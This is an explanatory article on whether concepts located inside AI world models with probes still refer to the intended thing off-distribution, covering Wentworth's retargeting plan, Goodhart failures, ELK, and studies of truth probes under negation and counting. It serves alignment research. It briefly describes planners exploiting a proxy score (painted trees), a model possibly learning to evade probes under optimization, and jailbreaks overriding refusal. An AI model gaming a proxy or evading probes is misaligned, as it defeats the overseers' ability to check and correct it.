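# Testing whether a concept found inside an AI still refers to the intended thing in unfamiliar situations

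## Pointing an AI at a concept inside its own world model

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. In most current methods, people or other models rate a system's outputs, and training adjusts the system until its outputs earn better ratings. A smaller group of proposals starts instead from a capable system's internal world model, the part that represents how things are and predicts what will happen. This world model may already contain something that corresponds to "what the user wants" or "human values". Researchers who found that concept could make it the system's goal directly, without first defining it in words or code.

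To find the concept, people need examples they already know how to label. A system that pursues the concept will then apply it in situations unlike any of those examples, where it may no longer match what people meant by it. Several methods might reveal the mismatch in advance, including tests on unusual cases, edits to the system's internals and searches for counterexamples. An objection to all of them is that people can only check cases they know how to judge.

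Researchers can already read simple world models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigated grid worlds. Researchers decoded a map of the grid from the model's activations and compared its moves with that map. An agent with a wrong map can miss the goal even though its moves make sense on that map, and nobody could tell this from the moves alone.

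### Activations, directions and probes

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers called activations. A language model computes one such list, often thousands of numbers long, for every token (a word or piece of a word). The numbers are the coordinates of a point, *h*, in a space with one dimension per number. Much research in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such networks, assumes that concepts correspond to directions in this space, or to flat subspaces spanned by several directions. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) calls this the linear representation hypothesis. A located concept is a direction, subspace or other feature of the activations that researchers have labeled with a human concept.

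The usual tool for locating one is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations to read off a concept. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, credit the linear version to Alain and Bengio in 2016. One collects inputs with yes-or-no labels, runs the model on them, stores the activations from one layer, often a middle one, and looks for the list of weights *w* that makes

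p = sigmoid(w·h), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

come out close to 1 on the positive examples and close to 0 on the negative ones. The product w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. It is the concept score, the number that says how strongly the located concept is present for a given input. The sigmoid squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1 and leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged. Working probes usually add a constant to the score and combine the scores of many tokens.

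Suppose a model has only two activations, and a probe for "the tree in this picture is healthy" has the weights w = (2, −1).

| Activations h | Concept score w·h | p |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0.5) | 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 | 0.92 |
| (0.5, 2) | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0.27 |
| (4.5, 6.5) | 9 − 6.5 = 2.5 | 0.92 |
| (10, 4) | 20 − 4 = 16 | 0.9999999 |

The top two rows are ordinary pictures, one of a healthy tree and one of a sick tree. The point (4.5, 6.5) is far from (1.5, 0.5) but gets exactly the same score, because the two differ only in a direction perpendicular to *w*, which doesn't affect the score. The point (10, 4) may lie far beyond every picture in the training set, but the formula still gives it a nearly certain score.

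### Retargeting the search

The best-known plan for turning a concept found inside an AI into a goal is "Just Retarget the Search", a three-step strategy that John Wentworth proposed in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022).

Researchers first identify the AI's internal concept for whatever they want it to aim at. Wentworth's candidates include human values, the user's intention, imitating humans, and corrigibility (roughly, accepting correction). This step isn't trivial even when the AI has a good world model. Wentworth's earlier post *Alignment By Default* gives the example of a detailed physical model of a forest, which contains everything there is to know about trees, but in which someone would still have to work out which parts are the trees.

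They then look for the internal search process, which takes a goal and works out how to reach it. In the follow-up post *What's General-Purpose Search*, Wentworth explains that such a process is "retargetable" if it accepts any goal from a wide class. For example, a route finder can plan a trip from Los Angeles to Seattle, and while doing so it can call itself to plan the shorter trip from Los Angeles to Sacramento.

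The remaining step is to make the located concept the goal of the search, by rewiring the search or setting its input. The system would then look for plans whose predicted results score highly on that concept.

The plan depends on two assumptions. One is the natural abstraction hypothesis. *The Plan* (2023), one of Wentworth's yearly posts on research strategy, states it as the claim that a wide variety of minds in the same environment converge on basically the same internal concepts. His standard illustration is a gas in a box. Collisions between molecules amplify any uncertainty about their motion, so after a short time only the energy, the number of particles and the volume help to predict anything. This is a fact about the gas, so it holds for a superintelligence as well as for a human. If trees and intentions are like energy in this respect, an AI will have concepts of them close to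 the human ones.

The other assumption is that training produces a general-purpose search inside the system. Some small-scale evidence supports this. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concerns an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Researchers decoded the agent's plans square by square from its activations and found signs of a search, including mistakes they suspect occur because the agent sometimes considers variations on a plan.

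In the comments under the 2022 post, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, doubted that the systems people will worry about work this way. He argued that no model can compare 10^100 plans with only 10^15 operations. If it compares ten plans, or a million, then most of the outcome depends on whatever generated those plans, and redirecting the comparison may not solve the problem. Wentworth replied that some shortcuts serve many goals, as straight-line distance helps with any route through a maze, and that people take on arbitrary jobs and work out how to do them. Shah came to accept the architecture as plausible but still expected real systems to be tuned more closely to the domains they were trained on.

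Wentworth also had reservations. He thought researchers would probably have to express the target in the AI's own concepts rather than pick it from a list, and they would have to find out by experiment which targets those concepts can express. He guessed that "user intention" or "human mimicry" would be easier to express than "human values". Researchers would probably have to repeat the retargeting throughout training to keep a half-formed search from settling on a bad goal. He regarded these problems as details. He worried more that the method does not seem robust enough for a superintelligence, because somebody still has to choose the right target, and if people aim such a system "at not-quite-the-right-target, game over". The target might also lose its meaning if the AI's basic concepts changed as it learned. The method would, however, remove the inner alignment problem, the risk that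 training leaves a system with a goal other than the one its trainers chose.

The plan had changed little by the end of 2025. In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth describes the 2023 and 2024 work on natural latents, a mathematical account of natural abstractions, as a major foothold, and says the search for the next one is wide open. Readers continued to doubt the plan's assumptions, and some questioned human values as a target. One commenter granted that a future neuroscience might make a person work on a mathematics problem for ten minutes. But the commenter thought it would be very hard to find a simple edit that kept the person working on it for much of fifty years, because habits, drives and principles throughout the mind would reassert themselves.

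Locating a concept could still be useful even if no retargetable search exists. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, a post from January 2023, lists routes that need only the concept: fine-tuning the AI to aim at it, or keeping only the world model and training a new decision-maker on top. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) did something similar to the first route but more modest. They trained probes on the activations of Google's open model Gemma-3-12B-IT to recognise whether an attempt to retract or correct a false claim had succeeded, then used the probes' output as a reward in further training. With probes also flagging its doubtful claims and prompting it to revise them, the new model produced 58% fewer hallucinations (false claims presented as fact) than the original.

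### Presence, use and reference

Three questions about a concept found inside a model are easy to confuse: whether the activations contain it, whether the model uses it, and whether it refers to the intended thing.

A probe tests whether a concept is present in a model's activations. If the probe labels new examples correctly, the activations carry information about the concept in the sense that smoke carries information about fire, an example from *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). A control is still necessary because a probe can score well by memorising which words go with which label. Researchers therefore train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its score from the first probe's.

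A model can contain information that it doesn't use. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses criteria for representation that the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023, one of which is that the system must use the information to perform its task. Researchers can test this with an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations, such as removing a direction and measuring how far performance drops. Wang and colleagues show that how well a probe can read a concept and how much the concept matters to the model are separate quantities. They followed 12 linguistic concepts through the training of two small language models and measured how strongly the models' prediction error depended on each concept's directions. Probe scores usually climbed and levelled off, while the dependence often peaked early and then fell, and for some concepts rose again later.

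The intended referent of a located concept is the thing in the world outside the model that the people choosing the concept mean it to pick out. *The Plan* (2023) gives the example of someone who plants a tree and wants it to actually be healthy, not merely to think that it is. A probe for tree health might instead find a direction that stands for "has a dense green crown", because this direction separates healthy trees from sick ones almost perfectly in summer photographs of a park. Interventions might then confirm that the model uses this direction when it describes the trees, even though the direction does not refer to health.

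This fault differs from a mistaken belief. A model with a true concept of tree health might take a plastic tree for a healthy one, and a closer look would correct the error. If the model's concept was actually green crowns, it isn't mistaken about the plastic tree, and no further information about that tree will lower the concept score. Wentworth calls it an "extremely central subproblem" to check that a network's concepts, once translated into natural language, robustly match what a person takes the words to mean.

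### Where a concept can go wrong

Familiar cases, such as more summer photographs of the same sort of park, come from the same distribution as the examples researchers used to find the concept. Cases unlike those examples are off-distribution, and there are three kinds.

A *novel* case involves new circumstances. A healthy larch has no needles in January, so a direction for green crowns gives it a low score. Ordinary changes can cause similar failures. When Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, they found that existing designs trained on short prompts failed to generalise to long ones.

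An *extreme* case lies far outside the usual range of something familiar. For example, a gardener gives a tree ten times the normal dose of fertiliser. For some weeks, the concept score is higher than ever because the tree's crown is thicker and greener than any in the photographs, even though its roots are dying.

An *optimized-for* case is one selected because it scores highly. A planner seeking the best possible "healthy tree" using only the score might order plastic foliage and green paint.

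A capable planner tends to find plans of that last sort. For example, a planner might compare a million plans using a concept score that closely tracks real tree health on all but ten of them. Those ten involve paint and have the highest scores, so the planner always picks one of them. An inspector who examines a thousand plans at random has only about a 1% chance of seeing any of the ten. A weaker planner that compared only a hundred plans would almost never come across them, so the same concept can work well in one system and fail in a more capable one. A commenter on the 2022 post says concepts can reach such edge cases because the AI keeps learning new things and because it may consider innovative plans that would take the world itself outside the range of past experience.

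The size of the typical error is not what matters here. Let S(x) be the concept score of a plan x and V(x) its real value on the same scale, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. If the planner chooses the plan x* with the highest score, then for any other plan y

V(x*) ≥ S(x*) − ε ≥ S(y) − ε ≥ V(y) − 2ε,

so the choice is at most 2ε worse than the best plan available. *The Plan* (2023) uses this bound to argue that Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to fail once people optimize for it, concerns generalisation and not approximation. A Soviet nail factory with a quota for the number of nails turns out useless thumbtacks, and with a quota for weight it turns out big lumps of metal. Each measure was tolerable over the range of things factories had been making, and each failed completely in some region that the factory then had every reason to enter. The bound holds only if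 the error stays small on every plan the planner can reach. A good average over familiar cases does not establish that.

It is less clear how soon the failure occurs in practice. Prasad and colleagues optimized a model against their probes for 360 training steps, and the rate of successful corrections rose. They ran the probes on the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training could raise its reward only by changing its text, not its own activations. In their setting, it was easier for the model to learn the behaviour than to evade the probes, though they think it plausible that further optimization would change this. They could also check that the corrections were good, because a stronger model with web search graded them and people audited the grades, but no such grader is available for a concept like human values.

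## Why agreement on familiar cases does not fix what a concept refers to

The lack of a trusted grader is the basis of the main objection to testing located concepts. In steps, the argument runs:

1. A check compares the concept's verdict on a case with a verdict that people already trust.
2. People have trusted verdicts only for cases that they can construct and judge.
3. The cases in which a wrong concept would do serious harm are not among these.
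4. So no check reaches the cases in which a wrong concept would do serious harm.

Each premise has a possible reply. A check may not need a trusted verdict. If researchers train two probes for tree health on the same labels and the probes disagree about a plastic tree, the researchers know that at least one probe is wrong, even if they don't know which. Researchers can also test the concept without a label for the new case by editing the model's internals. They predict how the edit should change the model's behaviour if the concept works as they think it does, then compare the prediction with what happens.

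People may also be able to judge more cases than they can think of. Hardly anyone would include a tree with painted leaves in a test set, but most people would see the fault if a search program produced the example. But some plans have effects that nobody would understand even with a full description.

Designers could try to keep the system away from the dangerous cases by allowing only plans that resemble tested ones. The fault might also appear in a milder form that people can judge. For example, a tree given twice the normal dose of fertiliser, instead of ten times, may already show some damage.

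The conclusion also does not follow from the premises, which establish only that nobody can compare verdicts on a dangerous case itself. Evidence from other cases could still bear on it. Astronomers can work out what stars are made of from laboratory measurements of gases because they have good reason to think the same physics holds in both places. A concept found inside an AI would need a similar link between tested and untested cases, such as a theorem about which concepts the data can identify, or a reason to expect that simple or natural concepts extrapolate correctly.

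### Counting what the labels leave open

Alignment researchers often use diamond as a test concept because it seems easy to define. *Ontology identification*, a reference page on LessWrong, describes a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. With a precise definition of diamond, its designers would not have to convey complex human values, but the page describes problems that would remain.

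Suppose researchers want to locate the concept "diamond" using labeled samples, and they record whether each sample has three properties: a carbon lattice (carbon atoms in the arrangement found in diamond), transparency and hardness. Every labeled sample has either all three properties or none, so the samples cover only two of the eight possible combinations. A rule for "diamond" must classify all eight combinations as diamond or not, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. The labels determine the classification of two combinations, which leaves 2^6 = 64 rules that fit every sample. This table shows three of them.

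| Object | Carbon lattice | Transparent | Hard | "Has a carbon lattice" | "Transparent and hard" | "At least two of the three" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear diamond (labeled) | yes | yes | yes | diamond | diamond | diamond |
| Cork (labeled) | no | no | no | not diamond | not diamond | not diamond |
| Black diamond | yes | no | yes | diamond | not diamond | diamond |
| Sapphire | no | yes | yes | not diamond | diamond | diamond |

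For any unseen combination, 32 of the 64 rules give the label "diamond" and 32 give "not diamond". Labelling a million more clear diamonds and pieces of cork would not eliminate any of these rules. Labelling a sapphire would reduce them to 32, and labelling all six unseen combinations would leave only one, but someone has to know which combinations those are. With ten properties there are 1,024 combinations, so 2^1022 rules would still fit after two were labelled.

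Nobody considers all 64 rules equally plausible, and a linear probe with a cutoff on its concept score can express only 33 of them. But those 33 include all three rules in the table, so restricting the search to linear rules still does not settle how to classify the sapphire.

In the diamond example the informative cases are missing from the data altogether. They can also be present but rare. Suppose a concept makes no errors in 300 cases drawn at random. If its true error rate were 1%, it would pass such a test with a probability of 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the researchers can be roughly 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. The bound applies only to cases drawn in the same way. Even there, the concept could be wrong every time in some regime that makes up one millionth of the distribution. The chance that 300 draws miss this regime entirely is

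(1 − 0.000001)^300 ≈ 0.9997.

The researchers would need about three million draws to have a 95% chance of seeing even one such case, and someone would have to judge each draw.

As with the painted trees, the odds are different for a planner. If it considers ten million plans from this distribution and the concept score is highest in the faulty regime, the probability that it picks a plan from that regime is about 0.99995.

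### Grue, quus and gavagai

Long before anyone looked for concepts in neural networks, the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the predicate "grue" to show that past observations alone are not enough to choose between two generalisations. An object is grue if it is green and examined before some future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But for the first emerald dug up after that date, the first generalisation predicts green and the second predicts blue.

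Whether a rule looks simple depends on the vocabulary in which it is written. Goodman used this point to answer the objection that "grue" is an artificial word with a date in its definition. He introduced a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue and examined before the date, or green and not examined before it. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen", and would find "green" artificial. This matters for concepts found inside a network because the network's internal vocabulary may differ from a human one. Critics of Goodman reply that the symmetry between the two vocabularies holds only in examples stripped of almost all physical facts. In realistic settings, green has connections to the rest of science that grue lacks.

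In 1982, Saul Kripke gave an example about what a person means by a word. Imagine someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 and says that by "plus" they mean addition. All their past answers also fit "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If they want to go on as before, should they answer 125 or 5 when asked for 68 + 57? If they say they were following a rule, such as counting out two heaps and then counting them together, the sceptic can ask what they meant by "count", since they have also counted only a limited number of things. Wittgenstein's work prompted the argument, but Kripke didn't offer it as a strict reading of Wittgenstein. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* quotes his description of it as "Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke".

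The sceptic's question also applies to the people who label the examples. They have labelled only a limited number of cases, and their own past use of the word is limited too. If nothing about them determines whether a strange object is a diamond, then in that case there is no intended referent for the concept found in the AI to match.

In W. V. O. Quine's example, a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. Williams (2008), in *Gavagai again*, summarises Quine's claim that even the ordinary word "rabbit" could refer to rabbits, to temporal slices of rabbits or to undetached rabbit parts, with no significant effect on which sentences are true. This indeterminacy is deeper than Goodman's because no later observation would resolve it. It is also less dangerous for a system that uses a concept's verdicts to choose plans, because a difference that never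 changes a verdict never changes which plan is chosen, whereas grue and green eventually give different verdicts.

A less famous example from Quine is closer to the problem with probes. Suppose a local fly tends to stay near rabbits. The native speakers know this, so they say "Gavagai" when they glimpse a blur in the grass with such a fly above it. The linguist has never heard of the fly and can't see why they say it. Quine found no clear way to separate what the word means from what everyone in the community knows about rabbits. A probe trained on the speakers' answers could learn to detect either rabbits or signs of rabbits, much as a probe for tree health could learn to detect green crowns instead.

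In practice, Quine's linguist tries a few cases to rule out "white" and "animal", then settles on "rabbit" because the linguist expects any people in rabbit country to have a short word for rabbits. That expectation is sensible, but it doesn't come from the answers the linguist has collected.

### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, bring the problem into interpretability research using tools from causal inference, the study of when data justify claims about cause and effect. They want researchers to first name the estimand, the quantity that would answer their question if they could compute it exactly. For a probe, the estimand is how well a classifier can read the concept from the activations, and for an edit to the activations, it is how much the output changes.

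The equivalence class is the set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot tell apart, which in the diamond example is the 64 rules. The evidence identifies a quantity only if all the hypotheses in the class agree on it. All 64 rules give the same verdict on a clear diamond, so the labels identify that verdict. The rules split evenly on a sapphire, so the probe can score high even though the labels do not identify the verdict there.

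Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and the other not. The filings look, weigh and feel the same, and can be distinguished only with a magnet. Similarly, what researchers can learn about a model depends on which interactions are available to them, and Joshi and colleagues treat two representations as equivalent for their purposes if they behave identically under all of these. This standard is reasonable for a scientist who wants to claim no more than the evidence supports, but it is less reassuring for an alignment plan, because a planner that searches through new situations may interact with the concept in ways that no researcher tried.

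Joshi and colleagues use computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder to sort claims by the evidence they need. The ladder has three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one. Their example is refusal, a model's habit of turning down harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply anyway.

| Rung | Question | What the evidence supports | What it does not support |
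|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations correlate with refusal? | A classifier can read refusal from this layer. | The model represents or computes refusal in this layer. |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations induce refusal? | Changing them here changes refusal under the tested conditions. | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect carries over to new jailbreaks. |
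| Counterfactual | For one prompt on which a jailbreak worked, which change would have caused refusal? | For this one run, that change would have caused refusal. | The same change works on other inputs, unless there is a model of the causal structure. |

To establish a counterfactual claim, researchers must first infer everything that produced the particular run they observed, then change one variable, then work out the new result while holding the rest fixed. Activation patching, a common technique that replaces some of a model's activations during a run, carries out only the second step. Joshi and colleagues conclude that most counterfactual claims in interpretability are really claims about interventions.

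Even perfect counterfactual knowledge of the network, the top of the ladder, would not establish what a direction refers to. Tree health is a fact outside the model, so somebody would still have to compare the direction with actual trees. Refusal is easier to check because it is something the model does, and anyone who reads the output can see whether it happened.

The same paper also discusses a feature that researchers have labeled "honesty" because it separates honest texts from dishonest ones. If the honest texts in their set were also more formal, the label "formality" would fit just as well. Joshi and colleagues therefore hold that the label applies to the feature only in combination with the set of contrasting examples. They propose testing the feature on several sets, including some in which the honest texts are not the more formal ones. This works only for correlations that someone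 has thought to test.

Published papers often don't mark these distinctions. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 made the first annotations under human oversight, and seven models classified the claims independently. About 53% of the claims could be read as making a stronger causal claim than the method justified, and 12% were two rungs too high, for example when a successful probe led to the statement that a model "encodes" something. A more lenient count lowered the 53% figure to 47%. The models agreed only moderately on the size of the gaps. The results concern wording, and Joshi and colleagues warn against using them as evidence that the papers' findings are unreliable. They cite the paper by Kramár and colleagues on probes for cyberattack requests as an example of careful wording, since it reports how well the probes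 perform and makes no claims about what the model represents.

Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a proxy task is informative only to the extent that it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. They are responding to Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, and several colleagues, who have argued for judging methods by their results on well-chosen proxy tasks. Joshi and colleagues cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question. For a located concept, a test on familiar cases is the proxy, and "green crown" is an explanation that also succeeds on it.

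### Can a method extend a concept safely by itself?

Many rules fit the same labeled cases. The LessWrong post *Implications of automated ontology identification* argues that even a cautious method, which extends a concept only slightly beyond those cases and only where the answer is certain, would have implausible implications.

The post responds to the Alignment Research Center's problem of "eliciting latent knowledge", which is how to find out what an AI's world model contains. In the standard example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. A *predictor* uses the video so far and a plan for operating the vault to predict the rest of the video. A *reporter*, which does the job of a probe, reads the predictor's internal computations and answers the question "Is the diamond in the vault at the end?" People can label only an *easy set* of cases, such as plans that use one of the vault's moving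 parts at a time.

An "automated ontology identifier" is a method that takes labels from the easy set and finds a reporter with two properties:

- It is *conservative*: it never answers yes when the truth is no, although it may answer no when the truth is yes.
- It is *helpful*: it answers yes in at least one case outside the easy set.

Now suppose such a method exists. Call the easy set E₀, and let B₁ be the set of cases in which the new reporter answers yes. Because the reporter is conservative, all these answers are correct, so researchers can add them to their labels. The enlarged easy set is

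E₁ = E₀ ∪ B₁,

which is strictly larger than E₀ because the reporter is helpful. The researchers train a new predictor on the larger set, apply the method again and get E₂, then E₃. They get stuck only if they can't find a predictor whose computations help with any of the remaining cases. If they always can, the only possible stopping point is the set of all cases. They began with plans that move one part of the vault and now have an oracle that is right about every plan, however strange.

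The post treats this as a sign that something in the assumptions is wrong, because extending a concept to unfamiliar cases often depends on what people want it for. In its example, the organisers of a paragliding event distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones, and then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local licence. The organisers could sensibly extend the distinction in several ways, and they chose according to their goals. An oracle that made all such choices correctly would need extensive knowledge of people's values, but its labels contained only answers to factual questions. A method that stopped at the right point would need the same knowledge, since people have most reason to revise a concept when it no longer serves their goals. The post concludes, without formal proof, that no method could offer both guarantees from a limited set of easy cases.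 It leaves open that people might come to understand a model piece by piece and find the concept themselves.

Readers raised several objections to the argument. One reader showed that a method can keep improving forever without covering every case. Another of the post's examples asks whether a Hungarian essay is about astrology, when people can judge only short, simple essays. A method could take an essay that is one character over the limit and ends in a blank space, delete the space and classify the rest. In the next round it could do the same for essays with two extra spaces, and so on. Every round is conservative and helpful, and the rounds never run out, but the method never reaches an over-long essay that ends in a full stop. The post's writers accepted this and suggested a stronger guarantee, under which each round must solve a fixed share of the remaining cases. At 10% a round, less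 than 1% would remain after 44 rounds, but that remainder could still include a one-in-a-million regime.

Other commenters objected that a system cannot create information by learning from its own answers. The post's writers agreed that no procedure can beat the best possible inference from the original labels, but replied that the rounds might be steps in computing that inference. This leaves open how much information the labels contain. In the diamond example, if all 64 rules are equally likely, the two labels contain no information about sapphires, and no number of rounds will produce any.

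The commenter who described the blank spaces also proposed a shorter argument without the rounds. Two possible settings could have the same labels and background information but different right answers for some case. In one, people mean "has a carbon lattice" by "diamond", and in the other they mean "transparent and hard". A method that must never wrongly answer yes has to answer no to the sapphire in both settings. The post's writers thought this argument proved too much. Classifiers trained on pictures of cats and dogs work, even though they could in principle have been meant to learn some other distinction. People also learn each other's concepts from a few examples.

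That reply supports learning, but the short argument only casts doubt on guarantees. An image classifier isn't guaranteed to be right about every unfamiliar picture, and the post itself attributes the difficulty to the combination of safety and generalisation. Labels alone cannot provide a guarantee that holds in both settings. Adding an assumption, such as that people's words refer to natural kinds of thing, could make a guarantee possible by ruling out one of the settings, but the guarantee would be only as reliable as the assumption.

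Giving up certainty removes the paradox. One commenter suggested that a system could extend its labels with steadily falling confidence, and the post's writers approved. But the confidence can fall quickly, as another commenter showed by imagining a machine with 20 switches, and so about a million states, half of them safe. If the method adds one state to its list each round, with a 1 in 1,024 chance of error, the chance that it labels all the safe states correctly is below 10^−222. The writers had hoped to reduce errors by training several reporters on different sensors, such as cameras and microphones, and accepting only unanimous answers. A commenter pointed out that no two sets of sensor data are completely different, because the same physics produces both. The reporters would also share their labels, so if the labels fit "green crown" as well as "healthy", every reporter could make the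 same mistake.

In another group of replies, the reporter can decline to answer. It could judge the easy cases and some difficult ones that have a clear answer, and say "ambiguous" for the rest. A planner that looks for a definite yes could then keep the diamond safe, and nobody would have to decide whether diamond dust is still a diamond. One reader thought that in many cases the diamond is unambiguously there but people can't tell, and that these are the cases that matter.

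The post doubts that a system could know which cases to decline. In its example, a robot surgeon turns a dog into its own mirror image. Every organ looks healthy, but the dog starves because its reversed molecules leave it unable to digest any food on Earth. Moving or rotating the dog would have been harmless, and so would mirroring a diamond. The post argues that a system could tell these changes apart only if it knew what people value in dogs and diamonds. The example doesn't establish that much, because the dog's starvation is a physical fact that a good world model could predict. The labels don't settle whether "healthy" covers only the state of the organs or also the dog's ability to stay alive, because the two went together in every dog the labelers had seen.

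One commenter observed that the pilots in the paragliding example had all been either both licensed and experienced or neither, so a careful system might notice that the two properties always occurred together and refuse to judge the foreign pilot. But the commenter added that if the unlicensed beginners happened to be called John, Sarah and Kelly, the system would also need some reason to ignore their names. Without reasons to ignore some of the 64 rules in the diamond example, a system that declined whenever any of them disagreed would answer only for the two combinations that people had already labeled.

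## Testing a truth probe on shifted cases

When several rules fit the same labels, researchers can eliminate some by testing cases on which the rules disagree. In the simplest version, they fit a probe on one kind of case and score it on another that differs in a known way. Truth suits this test because anyone can look up whether Paris is in France, and a program can rewrite thousands of such statements, for example by inserting "not", while keeping track of which are true.

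Most of the studies report an AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC of 0 means the ranking is perfectly reversed, so the probe is tracking something closely tied to truth but with the wrong sign.

### From one truth direction to two

The first truth probes date from 2022 and 2023. Burns and colleagues found a direction without labels by relying on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on labeled statements. Marks and Tegmark then argued that a single direction was enough. They found it by subtracting the average activations of false statements from those of true ones, and it carried over to other topics and sentence structures.

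Levinstein and Herrmann cast doubt on this work in 2024 when they found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on negated versions of the statements, as Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) recount in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler offered an explanation the same year, in which true and false statements differ along two directions. True statements always lie on the same side along the general direction, but along the polarity-dependent direction, true plain statements lie on the opposite side from true negated ones.

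This is enough to derive the failure. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. Apart from the topic and some noise, the activations are

h = t·g + tp·q,

where g is the general direction and q the polarity-dependent one. If a probe's weights w are scaled so that w·g = 1, and w·q = a, the concept score is

w·h = t + a·tp = t(1 + ap).

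| Statement | t | p | tp | Score if a = 0.5 | Score if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1.5 | −3 |
| Paris is not in Australia | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 | −0.5 | 1 |

With a = 2, the score is 3t on plain statements and −t on negated ones, so every true negation ranks below every false one. With a = 0.5, every true statement ranks above every false one, whether plain or negated. A training set of plain statements cannot distinguish the two probes, because p is always +1 there, which makes t and tp equal.

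A probe made by subtracting the averages for plain statements points along g + q. If g and q are perpendicular, a = |q|²/|g|², so the probe's ranking of negations reverses when q is longer than g. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured such a reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. A direction fitted on plain statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new plain statements and 0.079 on negated ones. Vicidomini also fitted separate truth directions for plain and negated statements and found a cosine of −0.415 between them, where 0 would mean perpendicular and −1 opposite. In the formula above, this corresponds to an a of about 2.4.

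In these examples, the product tp is +1 if the city and the country belong together and −1 if they don't, whether or not the sentence contains "not". A probe that weights q heavily therefore mostly detects whether the names match. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found this in two base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants. Probes fitted on plain statements about cities tended to score false negated statements above true ones, with an AUROC of about 0.18 in OLMo 2 7B and 0.16 in Apertus 1.5 8B. Laubrock concludes that the direction encoded whether the city and country belong together, regardless of negation. After the developers had fine-tuned the models on example dialogues, the same procedure gave AUROCs of about 0.69 for OLMo and 0.98 for Apertus.

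### From negation to counting and arithmetic

Poulis and colleagues tested more than negation. They assembled nine sets of 1,000 to 2,000 statements, half of them true, and varied the number of steps needed to check a statement.

| Task | What the statements involve |
|---|---|
| F0 | One fact: a city is in a country |
| F1 | One fact, negated |
| F2 | Two facts joined by "and" |
| F3 | How many of two listed cities are in a country |
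| F4 | How many of five listed cities are in a country |
| F5 | How many of six listed cities are in each of two countries |
| A1, A2, A3 | An equation with one, two or three arithmetic operations |

They ran the statements through four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and recorded the activations at the final full stop, by which point the model has processed the whole sentence. They trained a separate linear probe for each task at each layer, then tested each probe on held-out statements from its own task and on all the other tasks. The layer numbers below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers.

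From layer 4 onwards, a probe trained on the plain statements in F0 ranked new F0 statements almost perfectly, with true ones above false ones. But in layers 4 to 10, its AUROC on the negations in F1 was near 0, meaning it ranked almost all false negations above true ones. In the middle layers, it worked on negations too. A researcher who tested only plain statements would have had no reason to prefer layer 20 to layer 5.

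The relative size of the two directions changed as expected from the formula. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33%, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more. Poulis and colleagues interpret the two directions as a stage in the model's processing, not a lasting property of how it represents truth.

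Counting was harder than negation. At layer 25, the F0 probe transferred well to F1, F2 and F3 but did much worse on F4 and F5. A model can solve F3 without counting, by checking two facts in turn, and the probe results suggest that it did. Training on F3 did not help. An F3 probe reached only 0.57 on F4, while a probe trained on F4 reached 0.82. Even probes trained and tested on the same counting task did worse when the list had three cities instead of two, although a fourth and fifth city made little further difference.

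Arithmetic showed a similar pattern. A probe trained on single operations did well on those, worse on two operations and worse still on three. A probe trained on two operations stayed below an AUROC of 0.65 on three. Transfer in the other direction was much easier, as the single-operation probe averaged 0.96 on F0 to F2. The limits on counting appeared in all four models. But the harder statements were also longer, so Poulis and colleagues cannot rule out that length explains part of the effect.

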